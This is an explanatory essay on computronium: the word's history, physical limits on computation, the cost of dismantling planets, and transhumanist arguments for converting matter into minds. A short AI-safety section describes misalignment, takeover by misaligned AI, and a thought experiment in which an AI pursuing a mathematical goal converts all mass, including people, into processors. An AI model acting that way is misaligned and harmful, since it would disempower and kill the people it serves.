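# Computronium, the conversion of matter into computers, and the case for AI safety

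## What computronium is and where the idea came from

Computronium is matter arranged to do as much computing as that amount of matter can do. It is hypothetical, and the best arrangement depends on physics and manufacturing that nobody has yet mastered. The word has spread beyond computer science because some writers have imagined taking apart planets, stars and eventually galaxies and rebuilding them as computers. Matter conversion is the general name for turning such bodies into computers, or into whatever else an agent values. Some people have hoped for it, while others, worried about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), have warned that a powerful AI system might do it whether or not anyone wanted it.

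The idea began on a much smaller scale, with machines for simulating magnets and fluids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### A grid for imitating physics

In the 1980s Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus worked in MIT's Information Mechanics Group, which studied the physical basis of computing and ways to model physics by computer. Their main tool was the cellular automaton. *Invertible Cellular Automata* (Toffoli and Margolus, 1990) describes it as an endless network of tiny identical computers, all wired the same way and run by one clock. Each computer, or cell, sits at a point of a regular lattice and holds a few bits of data. At every tick, a fixed table $f$ determines the cell's next state from the states of certain nearby cells, its neighbourhood. The rule is $q'_i = f(q_{i+X})$, where $q_i$ is the current state of cell $i$, $q'_i$ is its next state, and $X$ lists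 the relative positions of the cells in the neighbourhood. Both $X$ and $f$ are the same for every cell at every tick.

Two features of cellular automata appealed to people who wanted to model nature. First, cells influence only nearby cells, and the same rule applies everywhere, as physicists think the laws of nature do. Second, the simulation is exact, because a cellular automaton tracks only whole bits, while a program that solves a differential equation has to round off its numbers.

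Margolus's 1998 essay *Crystalline Computation* gives an example simple enough to follow by hand. Each cell in a square grid holds a 0 or a 1, representing a tiny magnet pointing one way or the other. A magnet flips only if exactly two of its four neighbours are 1. It then matches two neighbours and differs from two both before and after the flip, so the total energy in the bonds between magnets never changes. The cells are coloured like a chessboard, and the black ones update first, then the white, so that no cell changes at the same moment as its neighbours. Updating the same colour twice in a row restores the previous grid, so the whole history can run backwards, as the microscopic laws of physics can. Margolus started with a grid of 512 by 512 cells, with one cell in ten set to 1 at random. After 100,000 steps, large domains had formed, some mostly 0s and some mostly 1s. A gentle ripple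 along the border between a region of pure 0s and a region of pure 1s obeys the wave equation exactly, although the rule contains nothing about waves.

Ordinary computers were poorly suited to such work. Margolus and Toffoli (1987) wrote in *Cellular Automata Machines* that, for large experiments, the advantages of purpose-built hardware were so great that "it becomes absurd to use any other kind of computer". Margolus also had a more ambitious reason for building these machines. Hardware that obeys the same constraints as microscopic physics, with local interactions and reversible steps, can in principle perform more logic operations in a given space and time, and waste less energy, than any other computer. It can also grow without limit by adding more of the same cells. The later meaning of computronium comes from this second argument.

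Toffoli and Margolus called such a grid "programmable matter". Toffoli's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a talk under that title at Argonne National Laboratories in 1990, and the pair published "Programmable matter" in the journal *Physica D* in 1991. The accompanying hardware, CAM-8, was a three-dimensional mesh of processors running in lockstep, each handling its own block of the lattice. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid about $2.8 million for it between 1989 and 1991, and the first units ran in 1992.

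The phrase "programmable matter" has since changed its meaning. The science writer Philip Ball notes in *Programmable matter kicks off* (2014) that people often credit the 1991 paper with the idea, and he describes the paper as speculation about tiny computing objects that sense their neighbours and rearrange themselves. Roboticists now use the phrase in roughly that sense. In CAM-8, though, the processors stayed put and only data moved. The matter was programmable in the sense that the same grid could simulate a fluid or a magnet.

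CAM-8 worked, but Margolus admits that it had less impact than its builders had hoped. It was about a thousand times as cost-effective as a supercomputer for the kind of problem it was designed for. But the fluid models it was meant to run were less suited to fast, turbulent flow than people had expected. Most researchers also already had supercomputers with software they knew, and funding for unusual parallel machines disappeared. The group never built a CAM-8 large enough to make new science possible.

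### Who coined the word

People usually date the word "computronium" to 1991 and credit it to Toffoli and Margolus, based on "Speculating in Precious Computronium", a report by the journalist Ivan Amato in the 23 August issue of *Science*. The report introduced the word to a large scientific readership, but it had already appeared in print eighteen months earlier, in a *Science News* feature of 17 February 1990 headlined "Computronium: The 'Element' That Imitates". The headline suits the MIT grid, a material meant to imitate other materials.

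Transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their biological limits, were already asking about the word's origin in the 1990s. In November 1998, on the mailing list of the Extropians, one of the movement's early organised groups, Christophe Delriviere asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined "computronium" or found it in a book. Leitl (1998) replied with a passage from Margolus's *Crystalline Computation*. Margolus uses the word there (one version of the essay spells it "computeronium") and cites his own 1992 chapter on the physical constraints on computing. That chapter came out after both magazine pieces, so it cannot be the first printed use, though a draft or a lecture may have circulated earlier.

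The word "computronium" was coined before 1991, though it is not settled by whom. The early evidence points towards the MIT group but doesn't show whether Toffoli, Margolus, a colleague or a journalist thought of the name.

### From research machine to best possible computer

Delriviere was already using the newer meaning in his question, where he took the word to stand for "optimized computational matters". The passage that Leitl sent him helps explain how the meaning could have shifted. In it, Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be large crystals of identical, reversible computing elements. Programmers would put any irregularity a task needed into the software and leave the hardware uniform. With elements the size of molecules, a small chunk of such material would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers in 1998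 combined. Margolus was still describing the MIT grid and still wanted to run fluid flow on it, but its main appeal was now its computing power.

Others near MIT were moving in the same direction. In 1994 Toffoli and Margolus won a contract titled "CAM-8: Moving Toward Ultimate Computation". A few years later Michael Frank, who wrote an MIT doctoral thesis on reversible computing, argued in *Ultimate Theoretical Models* that a reversible three-dimensional mesh of processors is an optimal design for computers that must scale up. If Frank was right, the old and new senses of "computronium" refer to nearly the same object, because the best possible computer would be a later version of the grid.

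The definition that prevailed, which dropped the grid, came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's long 2001 document on how to build a benevolent AI, has a glossary entry for the word. In December of that year, Yudkowsky (2001) posted a list of transhumanist definitions, partly from the institute's glossaries, in which computronium is matter transformed "into a computer of the maximum physically achievable efficiency". He didn't say who coined the word.

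Yudkowsky added that what counts as computronium depends on the level of technology one assumes. He thought a "rod logic", a proposed mechanical computer with sliding molecular rods, was probably too primitive, because each basic part takes hundreds or thousands of atoms. He considered three-dimensional quantum cellular automata more likely, along with exotic substances such as neutronium. The MIT design is one candidate among several here. The term can mean either the best computer physics allows or the best computer that a given civilisation can build. These may differ enormously, and later writers switch between them without always saying so.

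### Minds as software, and where to put them

Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces transhumanism partly to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment and to Francis Bacon's project of using science to master nature for human benefit. The movement's more distinctive claim, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, is that a human mind comes down to information, so a machine could be conscious too. If that is correct, a computer could run a copy of a person as software, which transhumanists call an upload. Transhumanists therefore had a particular reason to care about computing capacity, because how many people can exist, how fast they think and how long they last would depend on it. Much of the enthusiasm for computronium rests on this claim about minds, which is contested.

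The Jupiter brain, a single computer the size of a planet, came out of this way of thinking. Sandberg (1999) traced the phrase to Keith Henson, who had imagined rebuilding the whole planet as a computer that would run copies of him. The joke was that nine in ten people would one day be copies of Henson. Sandberg thought the novelist Olaf Stapledon was probably the first to suggest a planet-sized mind.

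In an October 1998 exchange on the list, Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think when light takes nearly a second to cross their brain. For Jupiter the delay is closer to half a second, which is still a long time for a computer. Grant accepted that such an object could run trillions of uploads in one shared reality, but doubted that it would be useful for much else. To avoid the delay, den Otter (1998) suggested running the essential self on a small part of the planet and using the rest for backup or for something like an unconscious.

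Another design, the Dyson swarm, is a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Sandberg (2000), in *Transhuman Page*, explains that the physicist Freeman Dyson originally proposed many independent collectors and habitats in separate orbits, and that Dyson admitted borrowing the concept from Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). The solid shell familiar from science fiction came later and works less well, because the star would exert no net gravitational pull on it and nothing would keep it centred.

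Robert Bradbury combined the swarm with computronium. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message from July 1999, he told the Extropians that the Jupiter brain was obsolete (Bradbury, 1999). A body that size cannot use the whole output of a star without melting, and if it were anywhere near solid, pumping coolant through it would waste most of its energy. He called his alternative the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, and was frank about wanting a good name. It would consist of shells of computers around a star, each running on the waste heat of the warmer shell inside it. Every shell would use a different computronium, suited to the temperature at its distance from the star. Bradbury estimated that one shell alone might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and a nested set 80 to 90 per cent, and that the whole structure would have 1,000 to 10,000 trillion times the thinking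 capacity of all humanity. He gave no derivation in the message.

Hedonium, a related idea, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The word can also mean matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever is valuable, though some writers prefer "utilitronium" for that. Computronium is defined only by its capacity to compute. It could run happy minds, miserable minds or an endless calculation that nobody experiences, so someone who wants a universe of hedonium may have no interest in a universe of computers as such.

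Novelists quickly picked up these ideas. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a reposted transhumanist glossary, credits Charles Stross with a verb for turning matter into computronium as early as December 1999. In his novel *Accelerando* (2005), humanity's successors take apart the solar system's planets to build a Matrioshka brain.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

None of these designs needs a hostile machine. Henson wanted Jupiter for himself. The link to AI safety depends on three further ideas.

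Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* defines greater-than-human intelligence as the ability to achieve goals more effectively than humans can, and in a wider range of environments. This includes doing scientific work and persuading, bargaining with and deceiving people. The definition doesn't specify what goals the machine would have.

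An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. This can happen without malice or an ordinary programming error. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback, and a system can perform well in training while its goals differ from the ones they intended.

Many safety researchers most fear a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. This would bring about humanity's disempowerment, a lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people died. A takeover does not by itself involve dismantling anything, so the claim that it would lead to a solar system full of computronium needs a further argument about why the AI systems would turn matter into computers. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same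 means, such as resources and continued operation.

### A hope, a prediction and a measure of the stakes

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, has an entry on computronium that presents the same scenario in two quite different ways, one of them as a hope. According to the entry, people who value intelligence for its own sake may think it good to convert all matter into computronium to run an AI. Behind this hope is the feeling that lifeless matter would be better if it could think. The entry's examples are the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and Yudkowsky before 2001.

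The same entry presents conversion as a grim prediction in a thought experiment. Someone gives a very capable AI the sole aim of settling a mathematical question, the Riemann hypothesis. More computing helps with the calculation, so the AI turns all available mass into processors, including people. Not every prediction of conversion involves a misaligned machine. In *Matrioshka Brains*, an essay also from 1999, Bradbury treats such structures as something technological civilisations will inevitably develop.

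The scenario can also help measure what is at stake. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have estimated how many lives or how much thought a civilisation could support if it made good use of the reachable universe's matter and energy, which they call the cosmic endowment. The larger the estimate, the more humanity would lose by going extinct or losing control of its future. This reasoning matters most to longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

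An argument can use any of these without the others. Someone who finds the hope repellent may still think the prediction is correct. Someone who expects that no machine will ever dismantle a planet can still cite the size of the cosmic endowment as a reason to prevent extinction. A researcher can try to stop an AI takeover in the next decade, for the sake of people now alive, without having a view on whether planets will be turned into computers.

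## How much computing matter can do

Physics limits how fast a piece of matter can compute, how much information it can store and, in some circumstances, how little heat it can give off. All of these limits lie far beyond what engineers can build today, and no single design comes closest to all of them. Hardware that gets the most computation out of one kilogram would vaporise if it were scaled up to the size of a planet, so a planet-sized computer has to run slower and cooler.

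### The speed limit

The usual starting point is a calculation by Seth Lloyd, an engineer and physicist at MIT. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that computes as fast and stores as much information as physics allows. He did not consider how anyone would build it.

The speed limit comes from a theorem that Norman Margolus, one of the builders of the MIT grid, proved with Lev Levitin. To compute, a machine has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from the first. Physicists call two perfectly distinguishable quantum states orthogonal. The Margolus–Levitin theorem holds that a system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy needs at least the time

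$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

to reach an orthogonal state, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. More energy allows faster changes.

Flipping a single quantum bit shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the bit has two energy levels, $0$ and $E_1$. Let the logical state 0 be an equal superposition of the two levels with a plus sign between them, and the logical state 1 the same superposition with a minus sign. The phase of the upper level rotates relative to the lower one at a rate $E_1/\hbar$. Half a turn takes $\pi\hbar/E_1$ and changes the plus sign to a minus sign, which flips 0 to 1. The average energy of an equal superposition is $E = E_1/2$, so the flip takes $\pi\hbar/2E$. No system with the same average energy can flip a bit faster. Small quantum computers that store bits in the spins of atomic nuclei already reach this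 limit, though only for the tiny energy with which each spin interacts with a magnetic field.

A whole computer shares its energy among many logic gates. If gate $\ell$ has energy $E_\ell$, the total number of operations per second is at most

$$\sum_\ell \frac{1}{\Delta t_\ell} \le \sum_\ell \frac{2E_\ell}{\pi\hbar} = \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}.$$

The total number of operations per second doesn't depend on the number of gates, because twice as many gates sharing the same energy each run at half the speed. To get the largest possible figure, Lloyd counted all of the kilogram's mass as energy available for computing. By $E = mc^2$, that is about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which gives a limit of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second.

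Theorists have since described hypothetical quantum computers that get more steps out of a given energy than Lloyd's figure allows. A firm speed limit therefore needs further assumptions, such as how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. But Lloyd's figure remains the standard reference point. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd later applied the same theorem to all the matter that could have influenced us since the Big Bang, and found that it could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations.

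### The memory limit, and a laptop as hot as a bomb

A system's memory depends on how many distinguishable states it can be in. A system with $N$ such states can hold $\log_2 N$ bits. Entropy, which physicists use to measure disorder, counts the same states, so the largest memory is

$$I = \frac{S}{k_B \ln 2},$$

where $S$ is the greatest entropy the system could have and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant.

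The most disordered form that a given energy can take in a given volume is roughly hot light. Lloyd calculated that a litre holding $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules of radiation would have a temperature of $5.9 \times 10^8$ kelvin. Its entropy, $4E/3T$, is about $2 \times 10^8$ joules per kelvin, which corresponds to $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ bits of memory. Including other kinds of particle would hardly change this figure, because ten thousand times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

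The ultimate laptop would therefore run at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd rounds to a billion. All its matter would have turned into energy, and from outside it would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Someone would also have to control every particle in it. By Lloyd's estimate, it could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations before it overheated, and even at that rate it would have to give off $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. The figure of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second is an upper bound, and Lloyd thought it unlikely that anyone would ever reach it.

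His second figure is more useful for thinking about computronium. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and each bit changed $10^{15}$ times a second through ordinary electromagnetic forces, the kilogram would perform about $10^{40}$ operations per second. Much faster switching would involve energies large enough to break chemical bonds. Reading the data would also be a practical problem, since even a memory of $10^{23}$ bits would take thousands of years to read at a trillion bits per second.

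A more general limit on memory, the Bekenstein bound, is named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. Whatever a region is made of, if it has radius $R$ and contains energy $E$ it can hold at most

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. For a kilogram in a litre this allows about $10^{42}$ bits, tens of billions of times more than the hot-light estimate, so it is rarely the limit that matters. A black hole does reach it. One kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have a radius of about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$ metres and could hold $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or about five petabytes. It would evaporate in about $10^{-19}$ seconds, after at most $10^{32}$ operations. Nobody could read out the result unless the radiation from the evaporating hole carried the information away, which was an open question when Lloyd wrote.

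### Landauer's limit

The Margolus–Levitin theorem concerns the energy a computer must contain. It doesn't require the computer to use that energy up. A different principle, due to the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum for the energy that a computer must turn into heat. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ gives off at least

$$k_B T \ln 2.$$

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. This halves the number of possible states, so the bit's entropy falls by $k_B \ln 2$. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much, usually through the random motion of nearby molecules. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

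The Sun emits about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. Spent entirely on erasing bits at room temperature, that would pay for

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{47}$$

erasures per second.

If every operation erased a bit, a single kilogram of Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer would give off about $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that strikes Earth. The Sun's entire output could power only about 13,000 tonnes of it, a bit more than the weight of the Eiffel Tower. A civilisation that computed this way would run out of power long before it ran out of matter. It might want planets for solar collectors, radiators or memory, but it would have no use for a planet's worth of fast processors.

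Working at a lower temperature helps, because each erasure costs less. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculated how far this could go for a shell of computers around the Sun. A larger shell is colder, so erasures are cheaper, but the shell also gets less useful work out of the sunlight, because its temperature is closer to that of space. The number of erasures per second is proportional to

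$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 - \frac{T_u}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the shell's temperature and $T_u$, about 3 kelvin, is the temperature of the surrounding universe. The maximum comes at $T = 2T_u$, about 6 kelvin. A shell that cold would have to be so large that sunlight took 26 days to reach it. Sandberg thought it impractical, because of both the material it would need and the delays.

### What reversible computing changes

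Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. It destroys no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release. An AND gate does destroy information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

The Toffoli gate, named after Tommaso Toffoli of the MIT group, avoids the loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, so the gate can compute AND without losing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The machine keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies out the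 answer, and then runs backwards to undo the record instead of erasing it. According to Sandberg, this modestly increases running time and memory use.

A reversible computer therefore has no minimum amount of heat per operation, because it can recover the energy it uses to change a bit. The Sun's output could still power at most $1.3 \times 10^{47}$ room-temperature erasures per second, but a reversible computer could perform many more operations than that.

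Some erasure is hard to avoid. Correcting an error replaces several possible faulty states with one correct state, which loses information. A computer that takes in unpredictable data from outside also can't always undo what it has recorded. Sandberg thought the energy lost to such erasure could be fairly small. If a bit sits in an energy well of depth $E$, the chance that heat will knock it out is proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, so a slightly deeper well prevents many errors. In a reversible machine, deeper wells don't add to the energy lost in error-free operation.

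### How far today's chips are from the limits

According to NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its 2026-generation Rubin chips performs $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second on four-bit numbers, or $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ on 16-bit numbers. A four-bit operation therefore uses about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ joules, roughly 17 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. A 16-bit operation uses about $6 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, roughly 220 million times that minimum.

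The comparison makes the chips look worse than they are, because multiplying two numbers takes many gates and erases many bits. To illustrate, if a 16-bit operation erased a thousand bits, the gap per bit would be about 200,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had historically doubled every two years. At that pace, a 220-million-fold gap would take about 55 years to close, if the trend lasted that long.

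Laboratory devices have come much closer. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth between two neighbouring energy wells. At 4.2 kelvin, the work per cycle was as low as four times Landauer's limit. This steady drive was not a true erasure, so the team used numerical analysis to estimate the energy an erasure would take, which came within a factor of ten of the limit.

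Keeping the device cold takes energy. Amir (2026) points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration removes much of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. When that work is included, an ideal erasure at 4.2 kelvin uses exactly as much energy as one at room temperature. A computer benefits from Landauer's formula at low temperatures only if its surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

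The gap is much larger per kilogram. Each Rubin chip contributes about $5 \times 10^{16}$ four-bit operations per second to the data centre's total. Even if the chip and all the equipment serving it weighed only one kilogram, and each of its operations counted as a thousand elementary ones, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would still be about $10^{20}$ times faster.

### Whether a best arrangement exists

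The physicist Suzanne Gildert objects to the idea of a best computing material. She argues in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”* that the power of hardware depends on the task. A machine with many small processors is well suited to updating a million independent pixels, but not to finding the hundredth value of $z_{n+1} = z_n^2 + 3z_n + 1$, because each step needs the result of the previous one and all but one of the processors would sit idle.

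Gildert concludes that there is "no magic ‘arrangement of matter’ which is all things to all people". She argues that matter that rearranged itself for each task would not get around this, because the rearranging would itself take computation, and whoever programmed it would need to know in advance what sort of problems were coming. A universal computer doesn't solve the problem either. It can run any program, but the theory doesn't guarantee speed, and an abacus would be slow at doing a company's accounts. In another of her examples, a helium atom settles into its energy levels on its own, while a desktop computer needs grams of silicon to calculate them approximately. Matter is most efficient at doing what it would do anyway, and making it do something else, such as predict share prices, adds overhead.

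Strictly speaking, "the best possible computer" has no meaning until someone says what it is for, and Lloyd's own analysis supports this. His limit on operations per second is the same for every design, but he recommends a compact machine for step-by-step problems and a spread-out one for problems that split into parts. NVIDIA's figures also show, on a small scale, that performance depends on the kind of computation, since the data centre does about 12 times as many operations at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit.

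But Gildert's argument does little to weaken the scenarios that involve computronium. When the science-fiction blog Futurismic discussed her post, one reader complained that she had overlooked reversible computing and Lloyd's work. Another accepted that nobody would ever reach the ideal, but said there was still a lot of room between current chips and the best use of the available materials. The second reply is stronger, because the scenario of a planet turned into computers needs only hardware far better than today's, and a gap of $10^{20}$ leaves plenty of room for that even if every design falls well short of the best one for some tasks. An agent with a single calculation in mind could also design its hardware for that calculation.

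### Why bigger is not simply better

In a 1999 study, Sandberg examined very large computers made of a very good computing material. Signal delay, which the Extropians had already argued about, becomes a bigger problem as a computer gets larger or faster. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a computer that takes a nanosecond per step has to be small for its parts to stay in step. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 km could keep all its parts in step only at about 25 cycles a second. A planet-sized computer therefore can't be a single fast, tightly connected processor, but its parts could run much faster if they worked mostly on their own and exchanged results occasionally, as computers on the internet do. The human brain has a somewhat similar structure, with quick reflexes and slower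 conscious thought.

Heat is a harder problem. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If each cubic metre generates $P$ watts and the surface can't get hotter than $T$, the two balance at a radius of

$$R = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P},$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Sandberg's post allows a temperature of 3,600 kelvin, about where molecular matter melts. At a power density typical of current processors, which he takes as 100 watts per cubic centimetre, the largest possible sphere has a radius of 29 centimetres. Matter that produced no more heat than a human brain could reach two kilometres.

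Coolant can carry heat out faster, but the pipes take up room. Sandberg considered a sphere of quantum dot circuits, a proposed kind of very small and efficient logic, one kilometre in radius. At full speed, cooling left well under one per cent of the volume for computing. Slowing the circuits to three per cent of full speed cut their heat output a thousandfold, and computing could then fill 86 per cent of the volume.

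The same slowdown allows the material to form a much larger sphere without coolant, a thousand times wider and with a billion times the volume. Each part does only three per cent as much work, but the whole does about 30 million times as much, using a billion times as much matter. Someone short of matter would therefore want small, fast, hot computers, while someone short of cooling or power would want large, slow ones. The usual definition of computronium, as much computing as an amount of matter can do, suits the first case, and planet-sized computers suit the second.

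Gravity sets another limit. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere of density $\rho$ and radius $R$ is $\frac{2\pi}{3}G\rho^2R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimated that diamond would give way at about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ pascals, when the work done in pushing neighbouring atoms together reaches the most their bonds can withstand. A solid diamond sphere reaches that pressure at a radius of about 9,760 km, roughly 1.5 times Earth's radius and a seventh of Jupiter's, so a solid Jupiter brain would have to be much smaller than Jupiter. A lighter structure could be bigger, because halving the density doubles the maximum radius. Sandberg also considered supporting a larger body with rotation, electric charge or streams of fast-moving pellets.

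In the study's appendix he sketched Zeus, a machine that stays just inside these limits. It is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of Earth, made largely of reversible circuits, with fusion reactors around it and a shield against radiation. Its processors, or nodes, are about 0.3 millimetres across, so that a signal can cross one in a picosecond, the time a node takes to switch. Each node has 100 links, nearly all to its neighbours, with only one in a hundred going to a distant part of the sphere.

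Those few long links take up almost all of the volume. Sandberg gave each one a cross-section of only $10^{-14}$ square metres, but the wiring still needed about 2,200 times as much volume as the nodes. Zeus is a ball of cables covered by a layer of processors about 1,350 metres thick. In a larger version, wiring would take up an even greater share. Doubling the radius allows eight times as many nodes, but the long links also become twice as long, so the volume of wiring grows sixteenfold.

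At its working temperature of 4 kelvin, Zeus's surface can radiate only about $10^{10}$ watts, the output of a few large power stations. That limits it to $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ bit erasures per second, hundreds of trillions of times fewer than the Sun's output could power at room temperature, so nearly all of its computation has to be reversible. A Dyson swarm, which spreads its computers over a vast area, can radiate far more heat, but Sandberg put the average delay between distant parts of one at 660 seconds.

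Sandberg concluded in a later post that an asteroid-sized computer would be far easier to build than a planet-sized one. He expected any planet-sized computer to use reversible computing or to be mostly storage.

### What it costs to take a planet apart

Before turning a planet into anything else, a builder has to lift its material out of its own gravity. Suppose the builder removes a sphere in thin layers. When the remaining mass is $m$ and the remaining radius is $r$, carrying off a layer of mass $dm$ takes energy $Gm\,dm/r$. For a sphere of uniform density, with total mass $M$ and radius $R$, the layers add up to

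$$E = \int_0^M \frac{Gm}{r}\,dm = \frac{3GM^2}{5R}.$$

For Earth this gravitational binding energy is about $2 \times 10^{32}$ joules, and slightly more with its dense core included. The Sun emits that much in about a week, so a civilisation that had surrounded it with collectors would need a week's output to take Earth apart. The sunlight that reaches Earth would take some 40 million years to supply the same energy, so a civilisation confined to the ground couldn't do it with solar power on any reasonable timescale. These times are minimums. If only one per cent of the energy went into lifting material, the week would become nearly two years.

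Taking Earth apart against its own gravity would require a little under 40 million joules per kilogram, less than burning a kilogram of petrol releases. Smaller bodies need much less, because at a given density the energy per kilogram rises with the square of the radius. Mercury would take less than 80 minutes of the Sun's output, and for an asteroid 200 km across the energy per kilogram is thousands of times lower than for Earth. A builder who wanted to get material with as little energy as possible would start with small bodies, and the first solar collectors made from them could power larger jobs.

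The formula gives about $2.3 \times 10^{41}$ joules as the energy needed to take the Sun apart, equal to 19 million years of the Sun's output. The true figure is perhaps two or three times that because the Sun has a dense core. Nothing in physics rules out taking it apart, but writers disagree about whether anyone would have reason to.

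## The case for turning matter into minds

The best-known reason for taking a star apart is that its matter and energy could support minds. The argument assumes that a mind can run on a computer, that a good life matters equally wherever and whenever it is lived, and that more good lives are better than fewer. Anyone who accepts all three premises has to regard a star shining on empty rock as a loss, because its energy could have kept people alive and happy. The argument takes the ordinary thought that it is good when people have lives worth living and applies it to everyone who could exist. A person can accept it without contempt for nature or for people as they are.

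Not all of the writers who did most to spread the idea accept these premises. Some care more about intelligence or pleasure than about lives.

### A universe filled with intelligence

Hans Moravec (1992), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached the idea through economics in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He expected robots to settle space because human bodies are so badly suited to it. At first, robots could grow by claiming empty territory. As the frontier shrank, success would depend on making better use of the matter they already had, and Moravec thought this would push every activity towards computation. The inhabited universe would end up as a "cyberspace" in which every bit stores or calculates something useful.

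He also worked out how many people would fit. By his estimate a human brain needs less than $10^{15}$ bits, a simulated body and surroundings bring the total to $10^{18}$, and a city of a million people takes $10^{24}$. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at $10^{56}$. If it takes 100 atoms to store a bit, one solar system has room for

$$\frac{10^{56}}{100 \times 10^{24}} = 10^{30}$$

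cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe. More than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass is in the Sun, so the sum already assumes that someone has taken the Sun apart. It also counts only storage. Nobody is alive in a stored city until a computer runs it, and that takes power as well as atoms.

People would not do well in Moravec's cyberspace. Programs there buy memory and computing time by selling their work, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear. The burden of a simulated body would put an uploaded human at a hopeless disadvantage. To keep up, people would first give up the body and then replace parts of their thinking with software bought from AIs, until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, Moravec said he didn't think humanity would last long under these conditions. This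 did not trouble him. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, he expected the robots to love us and asked whether anyone really wanted more millennia of the same human soap opera.

Moravec predicted that other minds would replace ours, and he was content with that because he admired them. Admiring them isn't enough for someone who cares about happy lives, because a market that rewards only useful work might fill the universe with brilliant minds that enjoy nothing.

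The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a gentler version of this case. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), an interviewer asked him whether expanding human intelligence was an end in itself. Kurzweil answered that we would eventually saturate all the matter and energy in our part of the universe with our intelligence, and that "you could say that's an end in itself". His book *The Singularity is Near* (2005) estimates that the universe's intelligence will be limited to about $10^{90}$ calculations per second unless our descendants find a way into other universes.

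Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), divides cosmic history into six epochs, from the formation of atoms to a last epoch in which intelligence spreads through the universe, "turning ordinary matter into computronium". Unlike Moravec, he expects humans to be part of that intelligence. In the fifth epoch, people connect their brains to computers, and AI becomes an extension of them instead of a competitor. The intelligence that fills the universe would then be ours, so it could spread without humanity losing out to AI. In the nearer term, Kurzweil hopes for cures for diseases, an end to ageing and material abundance. He also accepts that mishandling these technologies could threaten human survival.

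### Pleasure as the thing to maximise

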